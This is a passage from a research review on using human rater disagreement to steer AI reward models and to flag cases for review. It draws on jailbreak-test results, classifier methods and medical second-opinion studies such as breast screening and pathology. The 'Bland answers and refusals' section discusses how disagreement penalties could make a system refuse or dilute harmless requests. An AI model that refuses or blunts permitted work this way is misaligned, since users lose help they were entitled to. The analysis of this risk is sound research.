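In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) build a set of reward models that represent different groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Their system starts with many candidate models and puts the recorded votes in random order. It keeps only the candidates that agree with the first vote, then only those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any vote that would eliminate every remaining candidate. The system repeats this selection many times with new random orders, each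 of which can favour a different group's preferences. It then makes small random changes to the surviving models and starts again.

On the same jailbreak test, this set of models preferred the harmful answer in 17.6% of pairs when the team averaged their scores, and in 15.0% when it used the 10th percentile. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 66% in both cases. The penalised categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of pairs, only three fewer pairs than with the 10th percentile, so the test gives little reason to prefer either method. The disagreement again came from the two labelling goals.

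When a system makes a series of decisions, keeping a separate reward model for each group's preferences makes it possible to detect whether the same group keeps losing. Suppose two groups each use a system twice, and each time one group gains 10 points and the other gains nothing. If the groups take turns gaining, both end with 10, but if the same group gains both times, the totals are 20 and 0. The spread on each decision is the same in both cases, so a penalty on spread cannot distinguish them. The reward models can be used to distinguish them because each one scores both decisions for the same group, which gives that group's total.

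### Vetoes for small groups

Any rule that gives extra weight to dissatisfied raters can let a minority block an answer that most people want. The rule determines how small that minority can be. The table shows the fasting example with different shares of raters scoring the detailed plan 0. The other raters still score it 10, and the scores for the general cautions are unchanged.

| Rule | The plan loses when objectors exceed about |
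|---|---|
| Mean | 72% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 32% |
| Mean minus 2.33 standard deviations | 12% |
| DARC's cautious value | 8% |
| 5th percentile | 5% |
| Worst-off group | Any share, if the objectors count as a group |

A veto for 5% of raters may be sensible for advice that could kill someone but absurd for a political joke. A few careless or dishonest raters can also supply the low scores that trigger the veto. The max-min rule is the most vulnerable to this because it ignores a group's size. Its results also depend on how the developer or the algorithm divides people into groups.

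### Bland answers and refusals

In the fasting example, the penalty replaces an answer with a mean rating of 6 with one whose mean is 2.8. A system that did this routinely would be dull and often useless, even if raters disagreed little about its answers.

The tests offer some reassurance. In the jailbreak experiment, accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly fell. In the automated tests, DARC's answers were about as long as those the usual method chose (314 and 315 tokens for one model), and people rated DARC's answers higher. In an example about whether the US firearms agency violates Americans' rights, the usual method picked a fierce attack on the agency, which five raters scored 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC picked a calmer account of the agency's legal position, which they scored 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The rater who gave the attack a 9 gave the calmer answer a 7, but the average rose from 5.0 to 7.2.

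Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also report that the low-quantile rule clearly failed when applied to Bayesian REx, an older method that generates many reward models fitting the same votes. The share of harmful answers it preferred fell only from 28.3% to 27.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts dropped from 67.5% to 50.4%, about the level of guessing. The spread among those models apparently had little to do with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so penalising it discarded useful information and barely improved safety.

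None of these experiments counted how often a penalised system refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Testing whether a model picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt does not measure this. The omission matters because a low failure rate on jailbreaks does not show that a model is helpful. The standard model trained only on harmlessness labels had the lowest rate, at 3.7%, but could not recognise a helpful answer.

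A penalty does not automatically favour refusing, since raters can disagree about a refusal too. If half of them would be angry at a refusal and half at a full answer, both get a low score. The penalty then helps only if the model has also written something most people can accept, such as the answer about gentler training in the example of the badly behaved pet. Otherwise, the penalty picks the less contested of the two, and the user gets no sign that raters disagreed.

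### Harmless differences of taste

Most split votes in general preference data concern style, so a penalty learned from such data will mostly act on style. One of DARC's examples is a question about transposing the product of two matrices. The usual method picked a long explanation with a worked example. One rater gave it 3 because it was repetitive, and another gave it 8 because it was thorough. DARC picked a shorter explanation that every rater scored 7 or 8. The average rating rose, but the disagreement was about length and had no bearing on safety.

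Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can penalise an answer because some raters like it more. Suppose half the raters give one answer a 10 and half give it a 7, while everyone gives another answer a 7. Nobody prefers the second answer. But the first has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a penalty of two standard deviations lowers it to 5.5, and the second answer wins. Low quantiles and DARC's cautious value avoid this problem, because raising some raters' scores can never lower either of them.

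To avoid penalising answers over differences in taste, a developer could also collect separate ratings of harm and penalise only disagreement in those ratings. Two film summaries that divide raters on style would then keep their full scores, but an answer about sleeping pills that 40% of raters consider dangerous would lose points.

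## Predicting disagreement on new requests

A deployed system receives requests that nobody has rated, so to use disagreement as a warning, it has to predict from the text how people would vote. Reward models that estimate reward spread do this for a model's answers. Research on classifiers, which sort texts or images into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", offers three other methods. Suppose three out of five raters label a training request "unsafe" and two label it "safe".

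| Method | What the model learns from this request | What it returns for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | A disagreement score of 0.48 | A disagreement score |
| Soft labels | 60% "unsafe", 40% "safe" | The predicted share of votes for each label |
| Rater models | Each of the five raters' own vote | A predicted vote from each rater |

The score of 0.48 is the chance that two votes drawn at random, with replacement, will differ (1 − 0.6² − 0.4²). Only the rater models require data on who cast which vote. Split votes can come from slips and misunderstandings as well as real disagreement, and all three methods will learn to predict both unless the developer first removes the mistakes from the data.

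### Why calibration can hide a split

A developer could skip all three methods and rely on the confidence of a classifier trained on majority labels, but even a perfectly calibrated model can miss disagreement entirely, as Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. Calibration is the standard check on confidence. When a well-calibrated classifier gives labels with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. This check makes sense where every item has a right answer.

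Suppose 60% of raters call each of ten requests safe. One classifier labels all ten "safe" with 100% confidence. Its labels always match the majority vote, so a calibration check against that vote would score it as perfect, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% of raters who disagree. Another classifier labels all ten "safe" with 60% confidence, which matches the split among raters exactly, but the same check would score it as underconfident by 40 points. A developer who raised its confidence to correct this supposed error would remove the information that raters disagree.

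Checking a classifier's confidence against individual votes is not enough to show whether it can predict disagreement. Suppose it gives each of 100 requests a 60% chance of a "safe" vote, and 60% of the votes are "safe". The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but raters may have split 60/40 on every request, or they may have unanimously judged 60 requests safe and 40 unsafe, with the classifier unable to tell which were which.

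### Predicting disagreement directly

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by training models on disagreement itself. They used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A grade of 3 or more means the patient needs to see a specialist. Photographs typically had one to three grades, and on more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral.

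The team compared two ways to predict disagreement. In the first, they trained a classifier to predict the share of doctors who gave each grade (a soft label), then calculated disagreement from its predictions. In the second, they trained a model to predict directly whether disagreement about a photograph was high or low.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the first approach is biased when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor gives the first patient a 1 and the second a 3. The classifier is given only the photograph, so it predicts a 50% chance of each grade, which implies that two doctors would disagree half the time, even though they never disagree about either patient. A direct model learns a disagreement score of 0 from both patients and predicts 0 for a new patient with an identical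 photograph.

Calculating disagreement from averaged grades can overstate but never understate it for common measures such as variance. The size of the error depends on how much the typical grade varies among patients who look alike to the model. A classifier of chat requests could make the same error if it missed a detail that raters notice, such as a slang name for a drug.

Direct prediction also did better in an experiment where the model had all the information. The team blurred ordinary images by varying amounts and gave the blurrier ones less reliable labels. Direct prediction raised the AUROC for predicting disagreement from 0.76 to 0.88 on one set of images and from 0.79 to 0.85 on another.

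The gains on the retina photographs were smaller:

| What the models had to predict | AUROC, best classifier | AUROC, best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors give different grades | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors' grades are far apart | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| The majority grade differs from a consensus grade | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| The majority's referral decision differs from the consensus | 0.855 | 0.862 |

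The classifier's score of 0.766 in the first row includes improvements the team made to strengthen the comparison. The original classifier scored 0.734, so training the classifier carefully raised the score more than switching to direct prediction did.

The last two rows cover tests of whether predicted disagreement also indicates mistakes. For a separate set of photographs, three doctors graded each image alone, then discussed it and agreed on a grade. The models were not trained on these consensus grades, but their disagreement scores helped identify the photographs on which the usual majority grade was probably wrong. The team also ranked the photographs by how far individual grades differed from the consensus. The direct models ranked them about as accurately as a sample of five doctors' grades did, and the classifiers about as accurately as a sample of four.

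A direct score does not show which side would win. A request that 80% of people consider dangerous gets the same score as one that 20% consider dangerous, so a developer still has to predict the vote separately.

### Training on soft labels

A classifier trained on soft labels predicts both the label most raters are likely to choose and the share who will disagree. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three tasks: language inference, politeness and recognizing ambiguous images. They kept the underlying language or image model fixed and trained only a small network on top, so the labels were the main difference between the two versions.

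Soft labels raised accuracy on language inference from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference on the other two tasks. In Singh and colleagues' table, the distance between the predicted shares and the real votes fell by 32% for images, 13% for language inference and 16% for politeness. These reductions average about 20%, although Singh and colleagues report that the average distance fell by 32%.

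For a safety signal, it matters more whether the classifier is less certain about the items that divide people. The correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on language inference, and from 0.35 to 0.49 on images. These are clear improvements, but at a correlation of 0.28, the classifier's uncertainty accounts for only about 8% of the variation in disagreement.

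Soft labels work less well with few votes. If five people rate an item and split 3–2, the soft label is 60/40, though the split in a large group might be 80/20. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested training on one recorded vote at a time, so that an item with a 3–2 split gets one label in three of every five rounds of training and the other in two. On average, this teaches the model the same thing as a soft label. With 5 to 50 votes per image, models trained this way predicted the full distribution of votes slightly better than models trained on soft labels in every comparison, but each comparison had only five training runs and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. With all the available votes, the two methods performed equally well and much better than majority labels.

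Khurana and colleagues used hate-speech data with one to five votes per item. On that data, the classifier's confidence predicted its mistakes slightly less well with soft labels (AUROC 0.757) than with majority labels (0.781). The advantage of soft labels is therefore less certain with the small panels that most developers use.

### Modelling each rater

Averaging votes loses track of who cast them. If one rater always objects to insults and another never does, their votes on insults look like noise in a soft label, though each rater is predictable. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier that keeps the raters apart:

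1. A shared language model turns each post into a list of numbers.
2. A small separate layer for each rater turns those numbers into that rater's predicted vote.
3. In training, each real vote adjusts the layer of the person who cast it, as well as the shared model.
4. For a new post, every layer votes. The majority gives the label, and the variance of the votes gives the predicted disagreement.

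They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 people had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three votes per post. It matched the majority label better than a classifier trained on majority labels, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 59.5 compared with 57.3. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label classifier. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and gave worse results, because some raters had labelled too few posts.

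The variance of the predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did. But a model that predicted only a disagreement score did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who needs only a warning can therefore use this simpler method, which also works on data without rater identifiers.

Predicted disagreement was also a sign of error. The variance, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the system's label was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. One post read "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" Everyone who rated it called it hate speech, but only 8 of the 18 simulated raters did, so the system labelled it harmless. The prediction of a near-even split was wrong, but a system that requests review when predicted disagreement is high would have sent the post to a moderator, who could have corrected the label. Such a system can therefore catch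 some of the model's mistakes as well as posts that people really disagree about.

However, the warning misses some errors. Variance on overlooked hate speech clustered at both high and low values, and where it was low, the simulated raters nearly agreed that hateful posts were harmless. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest treating an uncertain "not hateful" as "hateful" because they consider such verdicts very likely to be wrong. Their averages do not establish this. Harmless posts had lower variance on average, but if they greatly outnumber hateful ones, most uncertain "not hateful" verdicts could still be correct.

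Models of individual raters need many labels from each person. In a second dataset, on emotions in online comments, 29 of the 82 raters had contributed fewer than 1,000 training labels, and the method beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. Without those 29 people, it did better on four. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses this problem by grouping raters who tend to agree and modeling each group. This approach needed only a few models and outperformed both majority labels and models of individual raters.

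### Choosing a jury

Once a system can predict each rater's vote, a developer can decide whose votes should count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a tool for this purpose:

1. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups.
2. The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen rater from the training data who fits the description.
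3. It predicts how each juror would rate the new comment, using methods from film recommendation systems, and averages the ratings.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.
5. It shows the developer how the jurors voted and how many of the juries would have decided differently.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If replacing one juror in twelve is enough, the case is close, and the developer can see whose views the verdict depends on, which a predicted share of votes could not show.

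Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members as the raters in a large toxicity dataset. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for every juror.

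The 14% is evidence that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. The design is compatible with the evidence that demographic traits predict individual votes poorly, because it fills each seat with a particular rater rather than a group stereotype. But the moderators could choose only among people in the training data. If only three non-binary people had rated comments, a jury with many non-binary seats would repeat those three people's opinions.

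### Crowd-Calibrator

Khurana and colleagues built Crowd-Calibrator, which compares the output of a classifier trained on majority labels with an estimate of how a crowd of raters would vote. The system abstains when the two are too far apart. For hate speech, the estimate comes from combining small models of individual raters. For language inference, it comes from a single network trained on items with 100 ratings each.

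The distance between the two predictions can be measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each label. If the base model gives "hateful" 95% and the crowd estimate is 60%, the probabilities for "hateful" and "not hateful" each differ by 0.35, so the distance is (0.35 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.35. Some versions add the entropy of the base model's prediction to this distance and compare the total with a threshold.

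The team compared this with the simplest alternative, abstaining whenever the base model's highest probability is low. The AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct label as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Test | Confidence threshold | Best version of Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference, items with 100 ratings | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Hate speech from the same datasets as the training data | 0.78 | 0.78 |
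| Unseen hate speech: Davidson dataset | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Unseen hate speech: Founta dataset | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Unseen hate speech: HateCheck | 0.56 | 0.83 |

On language inference, a system that had to be right 90% of the time could answer 36% of items using Crowd-Calibrator, but only 8% using a confidence threshold. The test had only 312 items, though. On two other language inference datasets, the best AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.53 and from 0.629 to 0.635.

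On familiar hate speech, the crowd estimate added nothing to the base model's confidence. The results on unseen hate speech are better, but the team reports each one for the pool of raters that worked best on that dataset. A developer would not know in advance which pool to use for new traffic.

Some of the gains may also come from extra training data rather than from disagreement. The rater models were trained on two collections of hate speech that the base model was not, so their predictions may differ from the base model's because they are better at classifying that kind of text. Separating the two effects would have required training the base model on the same extra data with majority labels.

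Both crowd estimators also use the base model's internal summary of a text as input, rather than the text itself. If the summary omits a veiled threat, the crowd estimate cannot reflect it either.

### Asking a language model how people would vote

A developer with no repeated ratings can show a general language model the request and the rating instructions and ask it what share of people would choose each label. Ni and colleagues tried this with models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on the Gab posts, the emotion data and the preference pairs in HelpSteer2.

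In 95% of comparisons, asking for the share gave a higher correlation with real disagreement than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Even so, the best correlation for HelpSteer2 was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For hate speech it was 0.46, compared with 0.55 for a much smaller model trained on thousands of human votes.

The models did especially badly on disputed items. In one test, Ni and colleagues used only items where the minority had between a third and half of the votes. A system that always predicted a 50/50 split would be off by at most 17 percentage points on these items. On HelpSteer2, the best language model was off by an average of 18 points.

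Models trained to reason step by step on problems with verifiable answers were worse still. They beat comparable models without that training in only 18% of comparisons on disputed items. Ni and colleagues read 40 of the models' explanations and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the others considered people's different backgrounds. Asking an ordinary chat model to reason before answering helped, so reasoning itself was probably not the cause. The experiment used the DeepSeek-R1 family and related models from early 2025 or before, so the result may not carry over to current ones.

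Predictions improve when the model is given particular raters' past votes. The Learning With Disagreements competition tests how well systems predict individual votes and the overall split. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams entered the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and language inference. The three best systems predicted each rater's vote first and then combined the votes.

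*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, a language model that was trained on other tasks of this kind and given between about 16 and 35 of a rater's earlier ratings before each new item. With only one earlier rating, the average error rose from 0.156 to 0.185 of the scale for sarcasm, and from 0.119 to 0.216 for paraphrases. Removing the raters' age, gender and other details made almost no difference. The result was similar for ratings of harmful requests in PluriHarms, where a person's own past scores improved predictions more than the group's average scores did.

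The winning system's lead over simple guessing varied widely. On irony, with 506 raters, it predicted 28.9% of votes wrongly, while always guessing the most common label was wrong on 31.6%. Its estimates of the overall split were off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for giving every item the same split. Results were much better for paraphrases, where only four people had rated everything and had written reasons for their scores. The competition had no data on AI safety, and every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so a company cannot assume that such a system would predict how people in a new country would react to an answer.

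Nakamura and colleagues found that a panel of models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed more on political texts that divided people. Most of the 13 models were also more likely to change their labels after small changes to the instructions when people disagreed about the text. A developer could therefore get a rough signal from one model by varying its instructions, though how well repeated runs work depends on the model.

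A panel needs capable models, since a weak one may misunderstand the task and disagree with the others for that reason. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one unclear set of rules with better definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha), and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer rules.

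That experiment also shows that predictions of disagreement can go out of date. A model trained on votes under the old rules would keep predicting disagreements that the new rules had resolved. A developer who changes a content policy therefore has to collect new ratings and retrain the predictor. If the predictor is instead a language model that reads the policy with each request, the developer may only need to give it the new text.

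## What second opinions achieve in medicine

Doctors often disagree about the same X-ray or tissue sample, and hospitals have long used these disagreements to trigger further review. Biopsies and follow-up can later show who was right. Researchers can therefore use medical data to test whether the cases that divide experts are more dangerous and whether a second look prevents harm, neither of which they can test with AI safety datasets.

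### Two readings of every mammogram

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Details vary, but the usual procedure is:

1. Each radiologist decides whether the mammogram looks normal or the woman should come back for more tests (a recall).
2. If both consider it normal, the woman returns to routine screening.
3. If they disagree, a third radiologist decides (arbitration) or several radiologists discuss the case (consensus).
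4. Women who come back have further tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue for a pathologist to examine.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second reading adds, using 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's verdict.

| | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
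| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| False recalls | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second reader detected 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%, and added 530 false recalls. Each additional cancer detected required about 1,200 extra readings and six or seven false recalls. Of the women recalled only because of the second reader, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first reader had recalled.

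### How split readings turn out

Several reviews of screening records have followed up women whose two readings differed. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screens in Norway. Smaller reviews cover a service in the English Midlands (Garnett, 2011, *Arbitration cancers*) and a unit in Northern Ireland (Robinson and Johnston, 2024, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*).

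| Place | Women recalled after a split reading | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 8,810 | 697 (7.9%) |
| English Midlands | 1,519 | 128 (8.4%) |
| Northern Ireland | 312 | 40 (12.8%) |

Arbitration had already removed many of the false alarms. In the Midlands, 27% of 5,635 split readings led to a recall, and in Northern Ireland 38% of 815 did. These services treat a split as a reason to look again, and they usually clear the woman after the second look.

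In the Norwegian data, 21% of the women recalled after both radiologists were suspicious had cancer. Among women both radiologists cleared, about 0.16% were diagnosed with cancer before the next screening round. Split readings fell between the two, as did the disputed answers in DisaBench. Neither dataset shows that disagreement adds any warning beyond the number of suspicious votes.

A second look can also fail. Radiologists in Norway dismissed suspicions about 117 women who were later diagnosed with an interval cancer, one found between screening rounds. Some of these tumours may have grown after the screening.

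Many of the cancers that only one of two readers flags are small. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reported that 85% of the abnormalities measured 15 mm or less. Garnett found that 61% of arbitrated cancers were that small, compared with 48% of those on which both readers had agreed. A rule that ignored suspicions raised by only one reader would therefore miss some of the cancers that screening is best placed to catch early.

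### Pathologists and breast biopsies

A biopsy can settle a dispute about a mammogram, but pathologists also disagree about biopsies. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 cases, each a single glass slide, from a set of 240, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three leading breast pathologists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case by reading it independently and discussing any differences.

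The diagnoses fell into four categories, from least to most serious: benign tissue, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive cancer. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer. In DCIS, abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists agreed with it | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious | Experts' own first readings agreed with it |
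|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Overall, 24.7% of readings differed from the reference. The rate in everyday practice is probably lower, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4% to 10% of routine biopsies. Pathologists at work can also examine more slides, order special stains or ask a colleague.

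The reference diagnosis is also only an opinion. The three experts all agreed on 75% of cases before their discussions, and Elmore and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that the panel predicts patients' outcomes better than the participants do. In one case of invasive cancer, two of the three experts at first missed a tiny area of invasion, which the group then confirmed at a meeting. A majority vote would have recorded the less serious diagnosis. This single case illustrates why a dissenter's reasons can matter more than the vote count.

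Pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They agreed with the reference panel in 63% of the readings for which they would have wanted a second opinion, and in 82% of the rest. But they would have wanted one for only about a third of readings, and nearly half of the disagreements with the panel (about 800 of 1,706) were in the other readings. Getting a second opinion only when the first reader feels unsure would leave those disagreements unreviewed.

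### Reviewing every case or only some

In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used the same readings to simulate second opinions. They formed every possible sequence of three pathologists who had read the same case, more than five million sequences. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the final diagnosis was the one that two of the three pathologists shared, or, if all three differed, the middle one on the scale from benign to invasive.

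The twelve strategies differed in which cases got a second opinion and in how experienced the readers were. The table shows four of them and the result without any second opinion.

| Cases that get a second opinion | Diagnoses that differ from the reference |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
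| All | 18.1% |
| All, with only high-volume pathologists as readers | 14.3% |

Reviewing selected cases can achieve most of the benefit of reviewing every case, if the right cases are selected. Getting second opinions when pathologists wanted them or laboratory policy required them achieved 5.5 of the 6.6 percentage points gained by universal review. About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a second-opinion policy, and most of those policies require review of new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Pathologists already agree on nearly all of these diagnoses, so reviewing them produced only a small improvement, which was not statistically significant. Such a review may still be worthwhile for an individual patient because the treatment is serious.

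The last row partly reflects who did the reading. High-volume pathologists, who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, differed from the reference in 21.5% of cases when reading alone, so second opinions lowered that rate by about 7 percentage points.

Another strategy was to get a second opinion whenever the first diagnosis was atypia or worse. This cut the share of benign cases given too serious a diagnosis from 12.9% to 6.0%. However, it cannot correct cases that the first reader wrongly calls benign, which made up 855 of the 1,706 disagreements with the panel in the 2015 data. Similarly, a developer who reviews AI outputs only after someone marks them unsafe will miss unsafe outputs that nobody marked.

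Second opinions helped most when the first diagnosis was atypia or DCIS, but atypia remained hard to diagnose. Under every strategy, more than 34% of final diagnoses for atypia differed from the reference, compared with 52% for single readings. In 12% of the simulated assessments of atypia, the three pathologists gave three different diagnoses. The rule took the middle one, which was almost always atypia, so the result counted as correct even though two of the three had diagnosed something else.

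Even with a second opinion, the final diagnosis also depended on who read the slide. Two pathologists working alone gave the same diagnosis 70% of the time, and two simulated second-opinion procedures did so 79% of the time.

### AI that decides who gets a second reading

Radiologists are scarce in many countries, and a second reading of every mammogram takes much of their time. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could limit that second reading to the women at highest risk. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results for the whole trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results on interval cancers.

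The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read, and at the end of each reading they turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. The radiologists made every final decision.

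| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

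Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, since the ratio was 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range still rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The result for interval cancers matters more than the number of cancers found, because extra detections could include tumours that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, though none of the additional DCIS was the lowest grade.

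MASAI is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but it does not show how much the selective second reading contributed. Radiologists in the AI group also had risk scores and marks, which may account for much of the extra detection. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women. A larger trial has begun in England and is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

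The MASAI score predicts cancer, whereas the models that Raghu and colleagues trained on retina photographs predicted disagreement between doctors. The MASAI trial therefore supports giving more human attention to cases with a high predicted risk. It did not test whether predicted disagreement could be used to identify the cases that need that attention.

### Learning when to hand a case to a clinician

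Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, compare an uncertain AI system to a doctor who consults a colleague about an unusual case. They argue that medical AI should be able to abstain so that a person can take another look. A simple version, which hands over every low-confidence case, helps only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right about those cases.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns this from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe the system, which appeared in the journal *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works with an existing diagnostic AI, without changing it:

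1. For each past case, the developer collects the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the result of a biopsy or other test.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths the estimates across nearby scores because cancers are rare. The UK data used to fit it had 243 cancers in 12,169 cases.
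3. The developer decides how much weight to give to finding cancers and how much to avoiding false alarms.
4. For a new patient, CoDoC accepts the AI's verdict if the AI has the advantage at that score. Otherwise, clinicians read the image in the usual way, without the AI.

Suppose 1,000 past mammograms scored just below the AI's threshold for reporting cancer, and 20 of the women had cancer. The AI would clear all 1,000 and miss those 20 cancers. If clinicians had found 14 of them and raised 30 false alarms, CoDoC would defer to clinicians on such scores only if the developer accepts about two false alarms for each extra cancer found.

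The team tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, with 39 months of follow-up. It compared standard double reading with two versions of CoDoC that deferred to double reading.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

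The last version would save about two thirds of the clinicians' work. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth. These results come from decisions that clinicians had already made. In live use, clinicians might read a case differently if they know the AI passed it to them, so CoDoC needs a trial like MASAI.

CoDoC also depends on how informative the AI's score is. The team tested it with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three. For the other two, the team showed that no rule for deferring based on the score could have improved results significantly.

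### Errors that both readers make

Double reading cannot trigger a review when both radiologists overlook the same cancer. In Norway, 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%) followed a screening at which neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious.

The split readings can be used to estimate roughly how many cancers both readers would miss if their errors were independent. Both readers flagged 2,327 cancers, and only one reader flagged each of the other 697. If each reader found half of those 697, each missed about 349 of the 2,676 cancers the other found, or 13%. If their errors were independent, each would also have missed 13% of the cancers the other missed, and both would have missed only about 52.

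Many of the tumours behind the gap between 52 and 735 may have been invisible or absent at the time, so the gap does not measure carelessness. But it shows that a low rate of disagreement can be a poor guide to danger. A third radiologist would be limited by the same image as the first two, so finding tumours that the image doesn't show takes another kind of examination or a later one.

Readers also stop being independent when one can see the other's verdict. In the UK, the second reader has access to the first one's opinion, as Dvijotham and colleagues explain. This may help explain a result in the London audit by Batohi and colleagues. Of the 57 cancers that only one reader flagged, the second reader had found 69%, whereas two independent readers of equal skill would each find about half. If second readers tend to endorse a recall they can see, fewer cancers will remain that only the first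 reader flagged. The second readers may also have been more skilled.

Letting the second reader see the first reader's opinion could also make disagreement rarer. In Norway, where the two readings are independent, readers disagreed on 23% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 8.5% in the London audit and 3.6% in the Midlands. The programmes differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

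Second readers in pathology may not be independent either. About half of the pathologists in the American study said they typically hide their diagnosis from the second reader. Elmore and colleagues' simulation combined readings by pathologists who had no contact with each other, so its gains may not hold when the second reader knows the first diagnosis.

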